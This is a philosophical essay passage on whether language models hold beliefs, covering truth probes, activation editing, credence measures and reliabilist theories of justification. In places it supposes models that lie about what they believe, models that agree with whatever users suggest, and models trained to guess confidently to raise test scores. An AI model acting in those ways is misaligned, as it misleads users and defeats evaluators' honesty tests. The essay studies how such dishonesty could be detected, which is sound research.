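The first term measures inconsistency and the second lack of confidence. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.3 to its negation. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the first term is (0.9 + 0.3 − 1)² = 0.04. The second term is the square of the smaller probability, 0.3² = 0.09, and the loss is 0.13. Without the second term, a probe that gave 0.5 to every sentence would have a loss of 0 instead of 0.25.

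The loss would also be 0.13 if the probe gave 0.3 to the true sentence and 0.9 to the false one. A low loss therefore does not determine which end of the scale means "true", and Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate. The probe's outputs do not measure the model's confidence either. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe giving 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is.

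Across ten datasets and five models, the probes of Burns and colleagues averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and probes trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. One would expect this if the activations still recorded the right answers while the output imitated the wrong answers in the prompt. However, most of the models tested were not misled, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

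### The test on negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated both methods on LLaMA 30b, a model Meta released in 2023. Azaria and Mitchell's method at first worked about as well as before, with accuracies between 69% and 97% depending on the subject and layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new statements were true, so guessing would have been right roughly 50% of the time.

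| Statements tested | What the probes had trained on | Accuracy across three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other subjects | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other subjects, without the negated sets | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All subjects, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | Other subjects | 72–77% |
| Negated companies | Other subjects, without the negated sets | 43–56% |
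| Negated companies | All subjects, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the probes often assigned a negated sentence the truth value of the original. Training on other negated sentences helped only a little, even though the training data then included the positive version of every test statement.

The method without labels did no better. The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In two of the three layers they had mostly learned to detect negation, giving an average of more than 0.96 to positive sentences and less than 0.04 to negated ones. A probe that gives 0.97 to every positive sentence and 0.03 to every negated one has a loss below 0.001, whether or not the sentences are true. Subtracting the group averages should have prevented this but did not for these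 sentences.

The test differed from the original experiments, in which Burns and colleagues mostly used longer and more structured prompts, such as film reviews with a verdict attached. Levinstein and Herrmann also accept that a better way of hiding the grammatical form might work. The models in both papers are now several years old, so the reported accuracies are poor evidence about current models, but the objections to the methods do not depend on which models were tested.

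### Why more data might not solve the problem

To train a probe with labels, researchers need statements whose truth is beyond dispute. Many other properties coincide with truth on such statements. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including being true and easy to verify online, and being accepted by the scientific community. A probe that tracked one of these properties would pass the usual tests. But a probe that tracked common belief could fail where opinion and truth differ, which is where testers most need it. For example, it could do well on the capital of France but fail on the capital of Australia, which many people think is Sydney.

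Dropping the labels does not help. For any proposition A,

Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1

Let A be the proposition that x is true and commonly believed. Its negation is that x is false or not commonly believed, and their probabilities again add up to 1. A state that tracked A would therefore be as consistent as one that tracked truth. Burns and colleagues relied on truth being the most prominent difference left between the paired activations after they subtracted the averages. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies this as an implicit assumption of their method and notes that it may be wrong.

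These arguments show that accuracy and consistency on some set of sentences can't prove that a probe has found the model's beliefs. It may still have found them, and using more varied sentences can rule out the alternatives one at a time. Levinstein and Herrmann, for example, suggest a way to get labels for cases where the model ought to be uncertain. Researchers could tell a model that someone will draw a ball at random from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, then train and test a probe on sentences such as "The ball drawn is purple", for which the right value is 0.4.

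### Changing the activations

The criterion of use needs a different test. Marks and Tegmark looked for directions in a model's activations that separated true statements from false ones. They then asked the model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, and compared the probabilities of the two answers before and after moving the activations from the "true" side to the "false" side. If such changes systematically make a model's answers worse, that is evidence that the model was using that state to represent truth.

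Asking a question that mentions truth is a narrow test, because a state might affect the model's use of the word "true" and nothing else. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test. In their hypothetical example, a user who wants to save money asks which of two record players to buy, one costing $50 and the other $75. Researchers push the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the $75 player "because it is cheaper", the state has affected its advice in the way a false belief would. In the Canberra example, the corresponding test would be whether the same edit changes both the model's answer about the capital and the city where it books the hotel.

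Such tests are harder to interpret for beliefs than for grammar. A model that represents "people" as plural should follow it with "are", and if researchers change the representation to singular, "is" should become more likely. How a change of belief should affect a model's output depends on the model's other internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as a truthful speaker, although the two will say different things. A change of output also isn't enough to show that a state represents truth, because a state that represents what most people believe may well affect many answers too. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether editing the state changes the model's plans or only its answers about popular opinion.

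Millière and Buckner describe a further check that uses the model's mistakes. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can test whether the probe classifies the subject as plural. If it does, and if shifting the activation to singular corrects the verb, then the mistake probably came from a false representation. This check could in principle help distinguish a model that says "Sydney" because it is mistaken from one that has the right answer but says something else. In their 2026 survey, they still report that current methods of measuring belief fail to meet all four criteria.

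### Whether coherence norms apply to models

Herrmann and Levinstein hold that incoherence counts against an internal state being a belief. Hofweber and colleagues instead treat coherence as a norm that a believer can violate and still have beliefs. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster cannot be irrational, because norms of rationality do not apply to it. They ask whether those norms apply to language models.

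Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that truth is belief's standard of correctness. Pretraining adjusts a model's states so that they help to predict text. Even an accurate internal model of the world is then correct only insofar as it helps with prediction, and an inaccurate one that helped more would be better. They conclude that a model with only ordinary pretraining generally has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world. There is also no reason why such a model should be coherent, since the text it learns from is full of contradictions. Fine-tuning for truthfulness can change both conclusions. They think that connecting a camera to the model in the right way, or training it on text that developers chose because it was true, might also change them.

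The argument about pretraining may also count against human beliefs. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people reproduce, yet Herrmann and Levinstein note that people came to track the truth, at least in some domains, as a by-product. If serving another end prevented a state from being a belief, it would be unclear how people could have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that selection gave human beliefs the function of being true because truth was useful. But then pretraining might give some of a model's states the same function, at least where truth helps prediction.

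Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition p. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model, let as(p) be the total probability of all replies that assent, and let ds(p) be the total for replies that dissent. The model's credence, or degree of belief, is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model assents to p with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2 and otherwise gives an evasive reply, its credence in p is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The definition doesn't guarantee that its credence in "not p" will be 0.25. If that credence were 0.5, the model would be incoherent.

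A theorem by the philosopher James Joyce shows what is wrong with incoherent credences if the aim is truth. We can score a pair of credences, one in p and one in not-p, by adding their squared distances from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so that lower is better. The incoherent credences 0.75 and 0.5 score 0.31 if p is true and 0.81 if it is false. The coherent credences 0.625 and 0.375 score 0.28 and 0.78, which is better in both cases. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever the truth is. This gives a model a reason to be coherent only if it aims at truth, so Hofweber and colleagues apply the argument to models fine-tuned for truthfulness and not to purely pretrained ones.

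A model that contradicts itself may be failing to meet this norm, or it may have learned its contradictory training text well. To separate the two, Hofweber and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. The group takes this largely as a sign that rational norms have some effect, though one would expect the same result from a model that had only learned its data.

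Their measure of credence has critics. According to Millière and Buckner, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that no one has a way to get from the probability of a word to confidence in a proposition. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a more immediate limit for tests of honesty. The measure captures only what a model reveals in its answers, so it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

### Shanahan's case against belief in a bare model

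In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) distinguishes the bare model, which only generates likely continuations of text, from the larger system that holds a conversation. When Alice asks a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda and it replies "Burundi", she may casually say that it knew the answer. Shanahan thinks this is harmless shorthand, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park. In his view, the bare model has been asked which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" doesn't require knowing any fact about the world beyond the words, and he thinks the same is true of "Burundi". A model may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, without believing anything.

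Shanahan concludes from this that a model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. This inference is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Levinstein and Herrmann note that an investor who cares only about profit may still need true beliefs about companies to make money. Experiments are needed to determine whether models track truth in order to predict text, and Shanahan's claim that they cannot is too strong.

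Shanahan has a better argument, which doesn't rest on what the model was trained to do. He holds that nothing counts as having beliefs about the world unless it can update them in light of evidence from the world. A person who doubts that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map or ask someone, whereas a bare model can't check anything. It can change its answer during a conversation, for instance if a user pastes in a news report that Australia has moved its capital, and Herrmann and Levinstein count this as a possible short-term update of belief. But the model on its own has no way to find out whether the report is genuine.

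Shanahan allows that talk of belief becomes more compelling for a whole system that regularly consults reliable sources and corrects its model accordingly. He still urges caution, because such systems did not learn language as people do, by living in a shared world with other speakers. He is also unpersuaded by fine-tuning, which in his view trains a model to produce words that are likely and would also please the raters. Hofweber and colleagues, however, think fine-tuning can give a model's states the aim of being true.

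### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

All these views make belief depend partly on what happens inside a system or on how it came to be. Schwitzgebel rejects this in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. On his account, to believe that Canberra is Australia's capital is to have a pattern of dispositions, such as tending to say so when asked, to go there to see parliament, to infer that Sydney is not the capital, and to feel surprised on reading otherwise in a guidebook. These tendencies hold only other things being equal, so a believer may still say "Sydney" to tease a friend. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain explains why she is outgoing, but being an extravert is just having the relevant tendencies, so someone with the same tendencies and a very different brain would be equally extraverted.

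He defends this by asking why people care about belief. In his example, two friends would say, feel and infer all the same things about Australia, although their brains work quite differently. If "believe" applied to only one of them, people would need another word for what the two share, and they would soon find that word more useful.

Feelings of surprise and confidence are part of the pattern, so Schwitzgebel thinks that something without conscious experience could at best be a borderline believer. He doesn't expect agreement soon about whether AI systems are conscious, but people will still want to describe what these systems are likely to do. He therefore introduces "belief*", which requires the right behavioural dispositions, and cognitive dispositions that can be defined in terms of behaviour, but not consciousness. A model could have the belief* that Canberra is the capital of Australia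 whatever its activations look like. Its history wouldn't matter either, unless a system needs the right history for its words to mean anything.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also start from observable behaviour. As Millière and Buckner report, they argue that models literally answer questions, and that because answering requires beliefs and intentions, evidence that a model answers is also evidence that it has them. This argument may infer too much about a model's mind from a single act. Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that models have stable beliefs, because models' answers can change with the wording of a prompt. Schwitzgebel's account handles such models more easily, since it treats mixed patterns of behaviour as in-between cases of belief.

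The disagreement with Herrmann and Levinstein matters most for a model that consistently answers, reasons and plans as if Canberra were the capital, but does so through thousands of narrow rules, with no single state that marks the sentence as true. Schwitzgebel can say that this model has the belief*. Herrmann and Levinstein could say that it tracks the truth in some sense, but not that it has a belief-like representation, so there would be no such representation for a probe to find. A tester would then have to rely on behaviour across many situations. If the model said "Sydney" in every situation she tried, she could not tell whether it was mistaken or lying, even if it would have acted on "Canberra" in a situation she did not try.

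## Reliability as a source of warrant

A model that treats Canberra as the capital of Australia in its answers, reasoning and plans may still have acquired that belief by luck. Reliabilists hold that a belief is well-founded, rather than lucky, if beliefs formed in the same way are usually true. A believer can meet this condition without having reasons or being able to state them, so reliabilism is easier to apply to language models than most theories of warrant. One could estimate a model's reliability by asking it thousands of questions and counting the right answers, but would first have to decide which questions test beliefs formed in the same way, and which part of the model's history counts as the way they were formed. Reliabilists have found that decision hard even when the believer is a person.

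### From causes to reliability

In a short 1929 note called *Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey proposed that a belief is knowledge if it is true, held with full conviction and obtained by a reliable process. Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, finds the same idea in an earlier paper by Ramsey about reasonable opinion. Ramsey thought that we can judge a single opinion only as true or false, but that we can also judge the habit that led to it. Suppose that whenever someone sees a yellow toadstool, she concludes that it is unwholesome. Her habit is good if most yellow toadstools are unwholesome, and her opinion about a particular toadstool is reasonable only because the habit is good.

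Ramsey's note attracted little attention. When philosophers looked for an answer to Gettier in the 1960s, Alvin Goldman first proposed a causal theory, on which a person knows a fact only if her belief has a suitable causal connection to it. David Armstrong illustrated the simplest version in his 1973 book *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, in a passage that *David M. Armstrong* (2012) reproduces. On this version, a person knows that a room is hot because its heat caused him to believe it. The theory also distinguishes between a model that learned capitals from atlases and one that learned them from a shuffled table. Mapmakers printed "Canberra" because it is the capital, and their maps shaped the first model's weights. The facts about Australia did not affect where the name appeared in the shuffled table.

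Armstrong raised two difficulties for the causal theory. First, a person might know today that she will be ill tomorrow, although tomorrow's illness cannot cause today's belief. He thought a causal theorist could reply that her present bodily condition causes both. The second case is more damaging. Someone is in such a deranged state that almost any strong stimulus makes him believe he is hearing a certain sound, and on one occasion the stimulus happens to be that sound. The fact causes his belief, but he does not know that he is hearing the sound. Armstrong concluded that the causal theory needs a reliability requirement, and that adding one makes the causal part unnecessary.

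Armstrong compared knowledge that does not rest on inference to a thermometer reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that such a belief is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth through laws of nature, much as a good thermometer's reading guarantees the temperature. Language models do not meet this standard for capitals. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, a model's weights would stay the same, and it would keep answering "Canberra", like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. The model does better when the country changes instead of the date. It answers "Paris" for France, "Rome" for Italy and "Canberra" for Australia, and the match is not accidental. Whether the model resembles a working thermometer therefore depends on which changes its answers have to track.

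In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), Goldman also turned to reliability. He no longer required a causal connection between the fact and the belief, and instead required that a reliable mechanism produce the belief. Armstrong had treated reliability as a replacement for justification in the traditional sense, which involved being able to give an argument, but Goldman soon used it to explain what justification is.

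### Goldman's definition

That account is called process reliabilism, and Goldman (1979) set it out in *What Is Justified Belief?*. He wanted to state the conditions for justified belief without using "justified", "evidence", "reason" or any similar term, so his conditions mention only such things as beliefs, truth, causes and frequencies. He noticed that the ways of forming beliefs we regard as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones.

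A process, in his sense, is a general procedure that turns inputs into beliefs. It has to be general because a single event cannot be right 80% of the time. On the simplest reading, its reliability is a truth-ratio:

truth-ratio = true beliefs produced / all beliefs produced

Goldman left open whether a process's reliability depends only on actual cases or also on cases that could realistically have occurred. He also set no exact threshold, but he did not require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false.

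For reasoning and memory this ratio is unfair. Good reasoning from false premises will often reach false conclusions, and memory cannot make a false belief true by preserving it. Goldman therefore asks how such processes perform when their inputs are true:

conditional truth-ratio = true beliefs produced from true inputs / all beliefs produced from true inputs

The definition is recursive, which means that it starts with beliefs that rest on no others and works upwards:

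1. If S's belief that p results directly from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input, it is justified.
2. If S's belief that p results directly from a conditionally reliable process that takes beliefs as input, and those beliefs are themselves justified, it is justified.
3. No other beliefs are justified.

A long argument can satisfy these clauses and still be unreliable. Suppose a model writes a ten-step chain of thought, and each step has a 95% chance of being right if the previous one was. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, although every step passes the second clause. Goldman acknowledged this in a footnote. He replied that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about such cases, and that one could strengthen the clauses for other purposes.

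The definition also needs a clause about defeating evidence. Goldman imagines Jones, whose parents tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and later developed false memories of that year. The story is a lie, but Jones has strong reason to trust his parents. He ignores them and goes on believing his memories, which are accurate. Those beliefs come from a reliable process, yet they no longer seem justified. Goldman therefore adds the condition that there must be no reliable or conditionally reliable process available to S which, if S had also used it, would have led S not to believe that p.

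Suppose a user shows a model a convincing but forged notice from its developer, warning that the geography in its training data was corrupt. If the model can weigh the notice but doesn't, then on Goldman's account its belief about Canberra is unjustified, as Jones's memory beliefs are. It is harder to say which processes are available to a model with a search tool. Goldman had in mind processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies, and he did not think that people must always gather new evidence. On that reading, a model's belief can be justified without a web search, but the model should take account of a page already in the conversation.

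The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jack Lyons and Bob Beddor criticized the clause over cases in which defeating evidence is itself defeated. If the user adds that the notice was a joke, the model could still have used the generally reliable process of believing notices from its developer, and would then have given up its belief. The clause therefore seems to count the belief as unjustified, even though the model no longer has that reason to doubt it.

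### Which process produced "Canberra"?

One candidate for the belief-forming process is the training that formed the model's state. Its inputs are text and feedback, its outputs are the resulting beliefs, and its truth-ratio is the proportion of those beliefs that are true. The model does not already believe the text, so Goldman's first clause applies. The other candidate is the computation in a single run, which takes in the prompt and what the model has stored and produces the belief from which the model answers. This is much like memory, so the second clause applies, and the relevant measure is how often the computation produces a true belief when the stored beliefs it draws on are true.

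Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the beliefs about capitals a model stored during training are true, and that its computation applies a true stored belief correctly 98% of the time. Then about 93% of the resulting beliefs are true, ignoring the rare cases where two errors cancel out. Either figure could be low while the other is high. For example, a model that agrees with whatever city the user suggests may have mostly true stored beliefs, but if users are right only 60% of the time, only 60% of its replies will be correct.

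Neither ratio is quite the proportion of true answers, because Goldman's outputs are beliefs and an answer is a string of words. A model that had true beliefs about every capital but lied about half of them would have a perfectly reliable belief-forming process and an accuracy of 50%. Counting right answers therefore measures the reliability of a model's beliefs only if the model generally says what it believes, which a test of honesty is supposed to establish.

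Goldman considered a version of his theory, terminal-phase reliabilism, that looks only at the last stage of a belief's formation. Someone who reasons impeccably from a mixture of justified and unjustified beliefs has done as well as could be expected with what she had, and in one sense she is justified. But Goldman thought this sense was less closely connected to knowledge, which requires that at least one entire history of the belief be sound. For a model, this means a faultless computation in the final run is not enough for knowledge if bad training formed the beliefs it used.

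A belief's history can also help justify it after the believer has forgotten that history. In another of Goldman's examples, Sally read about the benefits of broccoli in a newspaper's science section last year and still believes in them, but cannot remember where she learned of them. Goldman thinks her belief is justified largely because she acquired it from a good source, and that it would be much less justified if the source had been untrustworthy. A language model is in Sally's position for almost everything it learned in training. It may not be able to tell where it learned the answer "Canberra", but on a historical theory the source still affects whether its belief is justified.

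How much the quality of the training text matters depends on where the belief-forming process begins. With some hesitation, Goldman counted only events within the believer's nervous system, because justification seemed to him to depend on how a person deals with the information that reaches her. This restriction is awkward if applied strictly to models, because the algorithm that adjusted the weights worked the same way on the shuffled table as on the atlases. A reliabilist who ignores the quality of the text may therefore have to reach the same verdict on both models. Sanford Goldberg has proposed extending the process to include other people. He argues that if an informant's own belief falls just short of justification, a hearer who takes her word does not know either, even if the hearer did nothing wrong. His version fits language models better, because nearly everything they learn about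 the world comes from what people wrote. It counts the mapmakers' care in favour of the first model's belief and the software fault against the second's.

### What training rewards

Training can make a model reliable without teaching it to say only what it has good grounds for. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models produce confident falsehoods partly because common tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right, however small, scores higher on average by guessing. Developers who select models by their scores on such tests will tend to favour models that guess.

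Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a penalty. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2. A model that maximised its score would then answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right.

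Kalai and colleagues also argue that some error begins in pretraining, even if the text contains no mistakes. Facts such as an ordinary person's birthday follow no pattern, so a model that has seen one only once has little evidence to learn it from. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occurred exactly once, they would expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. By contrast, many texts mention the capital of Australia. A model's recall may therefore be highly reliable for some facts and close to useless for others, though the sentences it writes about them look the same.

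Rewarding guesses may not make a model's beliefs less reliable. A quiz contestant who writes "Sydney" because a blank scores nothing hasn't settled the question, and her guess is not a belief. If a model's guesses are like hers, training has made its answers less reliable without changing its beliefs. But if training also makes the model reason and act as though its guesses were true, it has made the model's beliefs less reliable too. The test score would be the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

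Training that rewards agreement with users can have a similar effect, because the truth-ratio of agreeing depends on how often users are right. It could be near 100% on the capital of France and very low on a question where many users share a false belief. A developer who tested the model only on questions that users generally get right would not notice the low ratio.

### Confidence and calibration

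Goldman's definition treats belief as all or nothing, but a model may be more confident that Paris is the capital of France than that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Ramsey had already suggested how to judge degrees of belief. If someone always thinks about yellow toadstools in the same way, her best degree of belief that a given one is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This standard is now usually called calibration. A process is calibrated if, for every confidence level r, the beliefs it produces with confidence r are true in a proportion r of cases. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers and 800 are right, it is calibrated at that level.

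Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. Tang describes a forecaster who knows that it rains in Bali on 70% of days in the long run, and so forecasts a 70% chance of rain every day, whatever the season. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy. Similarly, a model that named 70% of capitals correctly and reported 70% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but a user could not tell from its confidence whether to check the answer about France or the one about Australia.

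One alternative is the Brier score, the average squared distance between degrees of belief and the truth, where lower is better. The model that always reports 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a model that was certain of its right answers and gave no credence to its wrong ones would score 0. The Brier score therefore rewards distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But Tang and Jeff Dunn object that a process that produces only middling degrees of belief can never score well, even when the evidence supports nothing stronger. For example, someone who sees the dim outline of what may be a horse perhaps ought to be 60% confident that it is one, but the Brier score would penalize her for this.

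Tang's own proposal ties calibration to the grounds for a belief. A degree of belief x is justified if two conditions hold: the objective chance that the belief is true, given the grounds on which the person bases it, is about x, and the person has no fuller grounds that would give a different figure. The forecaster fails the second condition once she can see dark clouds. The model fails it too if its activations distinguish well-documented capitals from obscure ones and it reports 70% for all of them. If its activations don't distinguish them, 70% may be the best it can do. To apply Tang's account to a model, researchers would therefore need to examine the information available inside it as well as its scores.

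Anyone checking a model's reliability also needs answers that do not come from the model. Jonathan Vogel describes Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge reads but has never checked that it works. She notes that the gauge reads "full" and, trusting it, that the tank is full. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is always right. Each step seems to use a reliable process, but she has learned nothing about the gauge. A model that answered a hundred questions about capitals, marked its own answers from memory and reported a perfect score would be making the same mistake. Some epistemologists rule out such reasoning because it could never have counted against its conclusion.

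### The generality problem

The process that produces a belief belongs to many kinds at once, and each kind has its own proportion of true beliefs. Goldman noticed this difficulty in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman later made it one of the main objections to his theory. In their example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. The process he used is an instance of perception, of vision, and of seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. Someone has to choose which of these kinds is relevant before the theory can be used to judge whether Smith's belief is justified.

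The same thing happens with "Canberra". Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers ask a model 10,000 questions and that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is right at least 90% of the time.

| How one describes the process | Right answers | Truth-ratio | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 8,000 of 10,000 | 80% | No |
| Answering geography questions | 880 of 1,000 | 88% | No |
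| Recalling capitals | 194 of 200 | 97% | Yes |
| Recalling a capital less famous than another city in the country | 15 of 20 | 75% | No |
| Recalling the capital of Australia | 1 of 1 | 100% | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. The last row shows why we can't just use the narrowest description. If a process occurs only once, its truth-ratio is 100% when the belief is true and 0% when it is false, so every true belief would be justified. Conee and Feldman say the choice of description must be principled, fit our judgements about which beliefs are justified, and keep to the spirit of reliabilism. They doubt that any choice meets all three conditions.

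Goldman first suggested that a process should accept inputs with any content. He wanted to exclude processes such as believing whatever the Pope says, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. But the same restriction would exclude "recalling capitals" and leave something like "answering questions", which groups the model's correct answer about Canberra with all its wrong answers about chemistry and birthdays.

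Others look to psychology. James Beebe takes the relevant process to be an information-processing procedure, narrowed until dividing it further makes no difference to how often it is right. In the invented figures, the fame of other cities makes a difference, since the model is right on 15 of the 20 capitals overshadowed by a more famous city and on 179 of the other 180. The belief about Canberra therefore belongs with the 20 and is not justified. But perhaps the model does better when the capital has an unusual name, and better still when the country is also an island. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson argue that this kind of narrowing either fails to pick out a single process or continues until a belief counts as reliably formed just when it is true.

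Lyons's version of the psychological approach may suit models better than it suits people. He identifies the process with the full algorithm behind a belief, together with the factors that affect its performance in a lawful way, as lighting affects vision. Researchers can inspect a model's computations far more closely than a brain's. In the experiment by Merullo and colleagues, adding one vector often moved a model from a country towards its capital, which suggests that some models have a fairly general procedure for capitals. If so, "recalling capitals" would name an actual process in those models. But if a model works by thousands of narrow rules, as Othello-GPT may, each rule might cover so few questions that its truth-ratio would be largely uninformative.

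A different approach starts from how people ordinarily describe belief-forming processes. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them. The viewers largely agreed on which verbs to use, and their estimates of the characters' reliability correlated with their judgements of whether the beliefs were justified. People might not agree in the same way about a language model. Some might say that it remembered the capital and others that it predicted the next word, and those descriptions suggest very different truth-ratios.

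Reliabilists also reply that the problem is not theirs alone. Juan Comesaña argues that anyone who says a belief must be based on good evidence has to explain what basing is, and will face a similar choice. Goldman makes a more practical point with the example of Geraldine, who makes more than 80% of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry can tell that she has some reliable way of shooting without being able to specify it. This seems right, and people already judge most software this way. The approach works less well where different descriptions lead to opposite verdicts, as they do for Canberra. In such cases, a tester who reports that a model is "reliable" should also say what it is reliable at.

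That description should also include the date. Matthew Frise notes that a process can become more or less reliable over time, as weather forecasting has, and asks which period counts when we judge its reliability. A model's weights can stay fixed for years while governments, prices and occasionally capital cities change. Its recall of capitals would therefore become less reliable very slowly, and its recall of ministers quite fast.

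### Norman and Truetemp

BonJour's clairvoyant Norman is perfectly reliable but has no evidence that he is. If his belief about the President is unjustified, reliability is not enough for justification. Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is a similar case. A surgeon has implanted a device in his head that measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp does not know about the device. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, accepts this without wondering why, and is right. Lehrer thought that Truetemp has correct information but does not know the temperature.

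Goldman's main reply is to explain why we judge such cases as we do. In his later work he suggested that we carry mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, compiled by observing how they perform in the actual world. When we hear about Norman, we compare his power with the items on our lists. The nearest match is extrasensory perception, which we regard as bogus, so we call his belief unjustified even though the story stipulates that he is reliable. This explains our reaction but doesn't make it correct, and it means that our judgements about new kinds of believer depend on what we compare them to. We will approve of a model's recall if we compare it to human memory, but not if we compare it to a parrot.

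Goldman also suggested that Norman's belief might be justified at first but defeated. Norman could reflect that people do not generally know where the President is without being told, and Truetemp could reflect that nobody can feel the temperature to the nearest degree. A language model's training text may provide material for such reflection, such as reports that models make things up. A model that took these reports seriously would have some reason to doubt its recall of an obscure birthday, but much less reason to doubt its recall of capitals if the same reports said that models rarely get those wrong.

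Lyons adds a requirement instead. He holds that a belief that does not rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a "primal system", such as human vision. The believer cannot observe the reasoning behind such a system's outputs, and the system developed through both learning and innate constraints. He thinks BonJour's readers imagine that Norman gained his power recently and by accident, perhaps through contact with radioactive waste, so the power does not meet the condition on development. Truetemp's device seems to fail that condition too. A model's recall of capitals comes closer to meeting Lyons's requirement than one might expect. The model usually cannot observe how its recall works, and the recall developed through learning in a network whose structure the developers had fixed in advance, though it is debatable whether that structure counts as innate. A fact that an engineer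 had written directly into the weights would be more like Truetemp's beliefs about temperature.

Comesaña answers that a belief is justified only if the believer bases it on evidence and forming that belief on that evidence is reliable. Norman has no evidence about the President, so his belief is not justified. Comesaña takes evidence to consist of mental states, which raises the question of what a model's evidence for "Canberra" would be. If the atlas page is in the prompt, the model's representation of that page is a natural candidate. If the model is recalling what it learned in training, the only candidate may be the stored belief itself.

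Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts the intuition behind Norman's case and applies it to language models. Hila grants that models come close to meeting the reliabilist's standard, because they reliably pass on information that people have already justified. But in Hila's view they lack reflective justification, which requires access to well-grounded reasons, and only reflective justification produces knowledge. This position is consistent, but it excludes much human knowledge unless it makes some allowance for people like Sally, who have forgotten their reasons. Hila does make an allowance for people who consistently check that their sources are reliable. A model that searched for and compared sources might begin to meet that condition too.

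### The demon's victims

The clairvoyant case seems to show that reliability is not enough for justification. Another well-known case suggests that it is not necessary either. An evil demon gives the people of some world experiences exactly like ours, but nothing they seem to see is there. Their perceptual beliefs are nearly all false, so perception in their world is unreliable. Yet they respond to their experiences just as we do, and it seems harsh to call their beliefs unjustified.

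Suppose that in another world the capital of Australia is Melbourne, but a demon has forged every atlas and government page there to match ours. A model trained on them would have the same weights as one trained here. Both would answer "Canberra", but only ours would be right. An internalist will say that the two models are equally justified.

Many reliabilists try to agree that the victims are justified. Ernest Sosa and Comesaña distinguish whether a process is reliable in our world from whether it is reliable in the believer's. The victims' perception is reliable in our world but not in theirs, so their beliefs are justified in one sense and not in the other. The approved lists give a similar result, since perception is on our list of good processes wherever it takes place. Other reliabilists deny that the victims are justified. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what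 she knows, in which case the victims have less evidence than we do, and several philosophers add that the victims' beliefs are still blameless. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, it makes sense to ask about reliability in the world where she will use it. The forged text would excuse the second model's answer, but a traveller who relied on that answer to visit parliament would still go to the wrong city.

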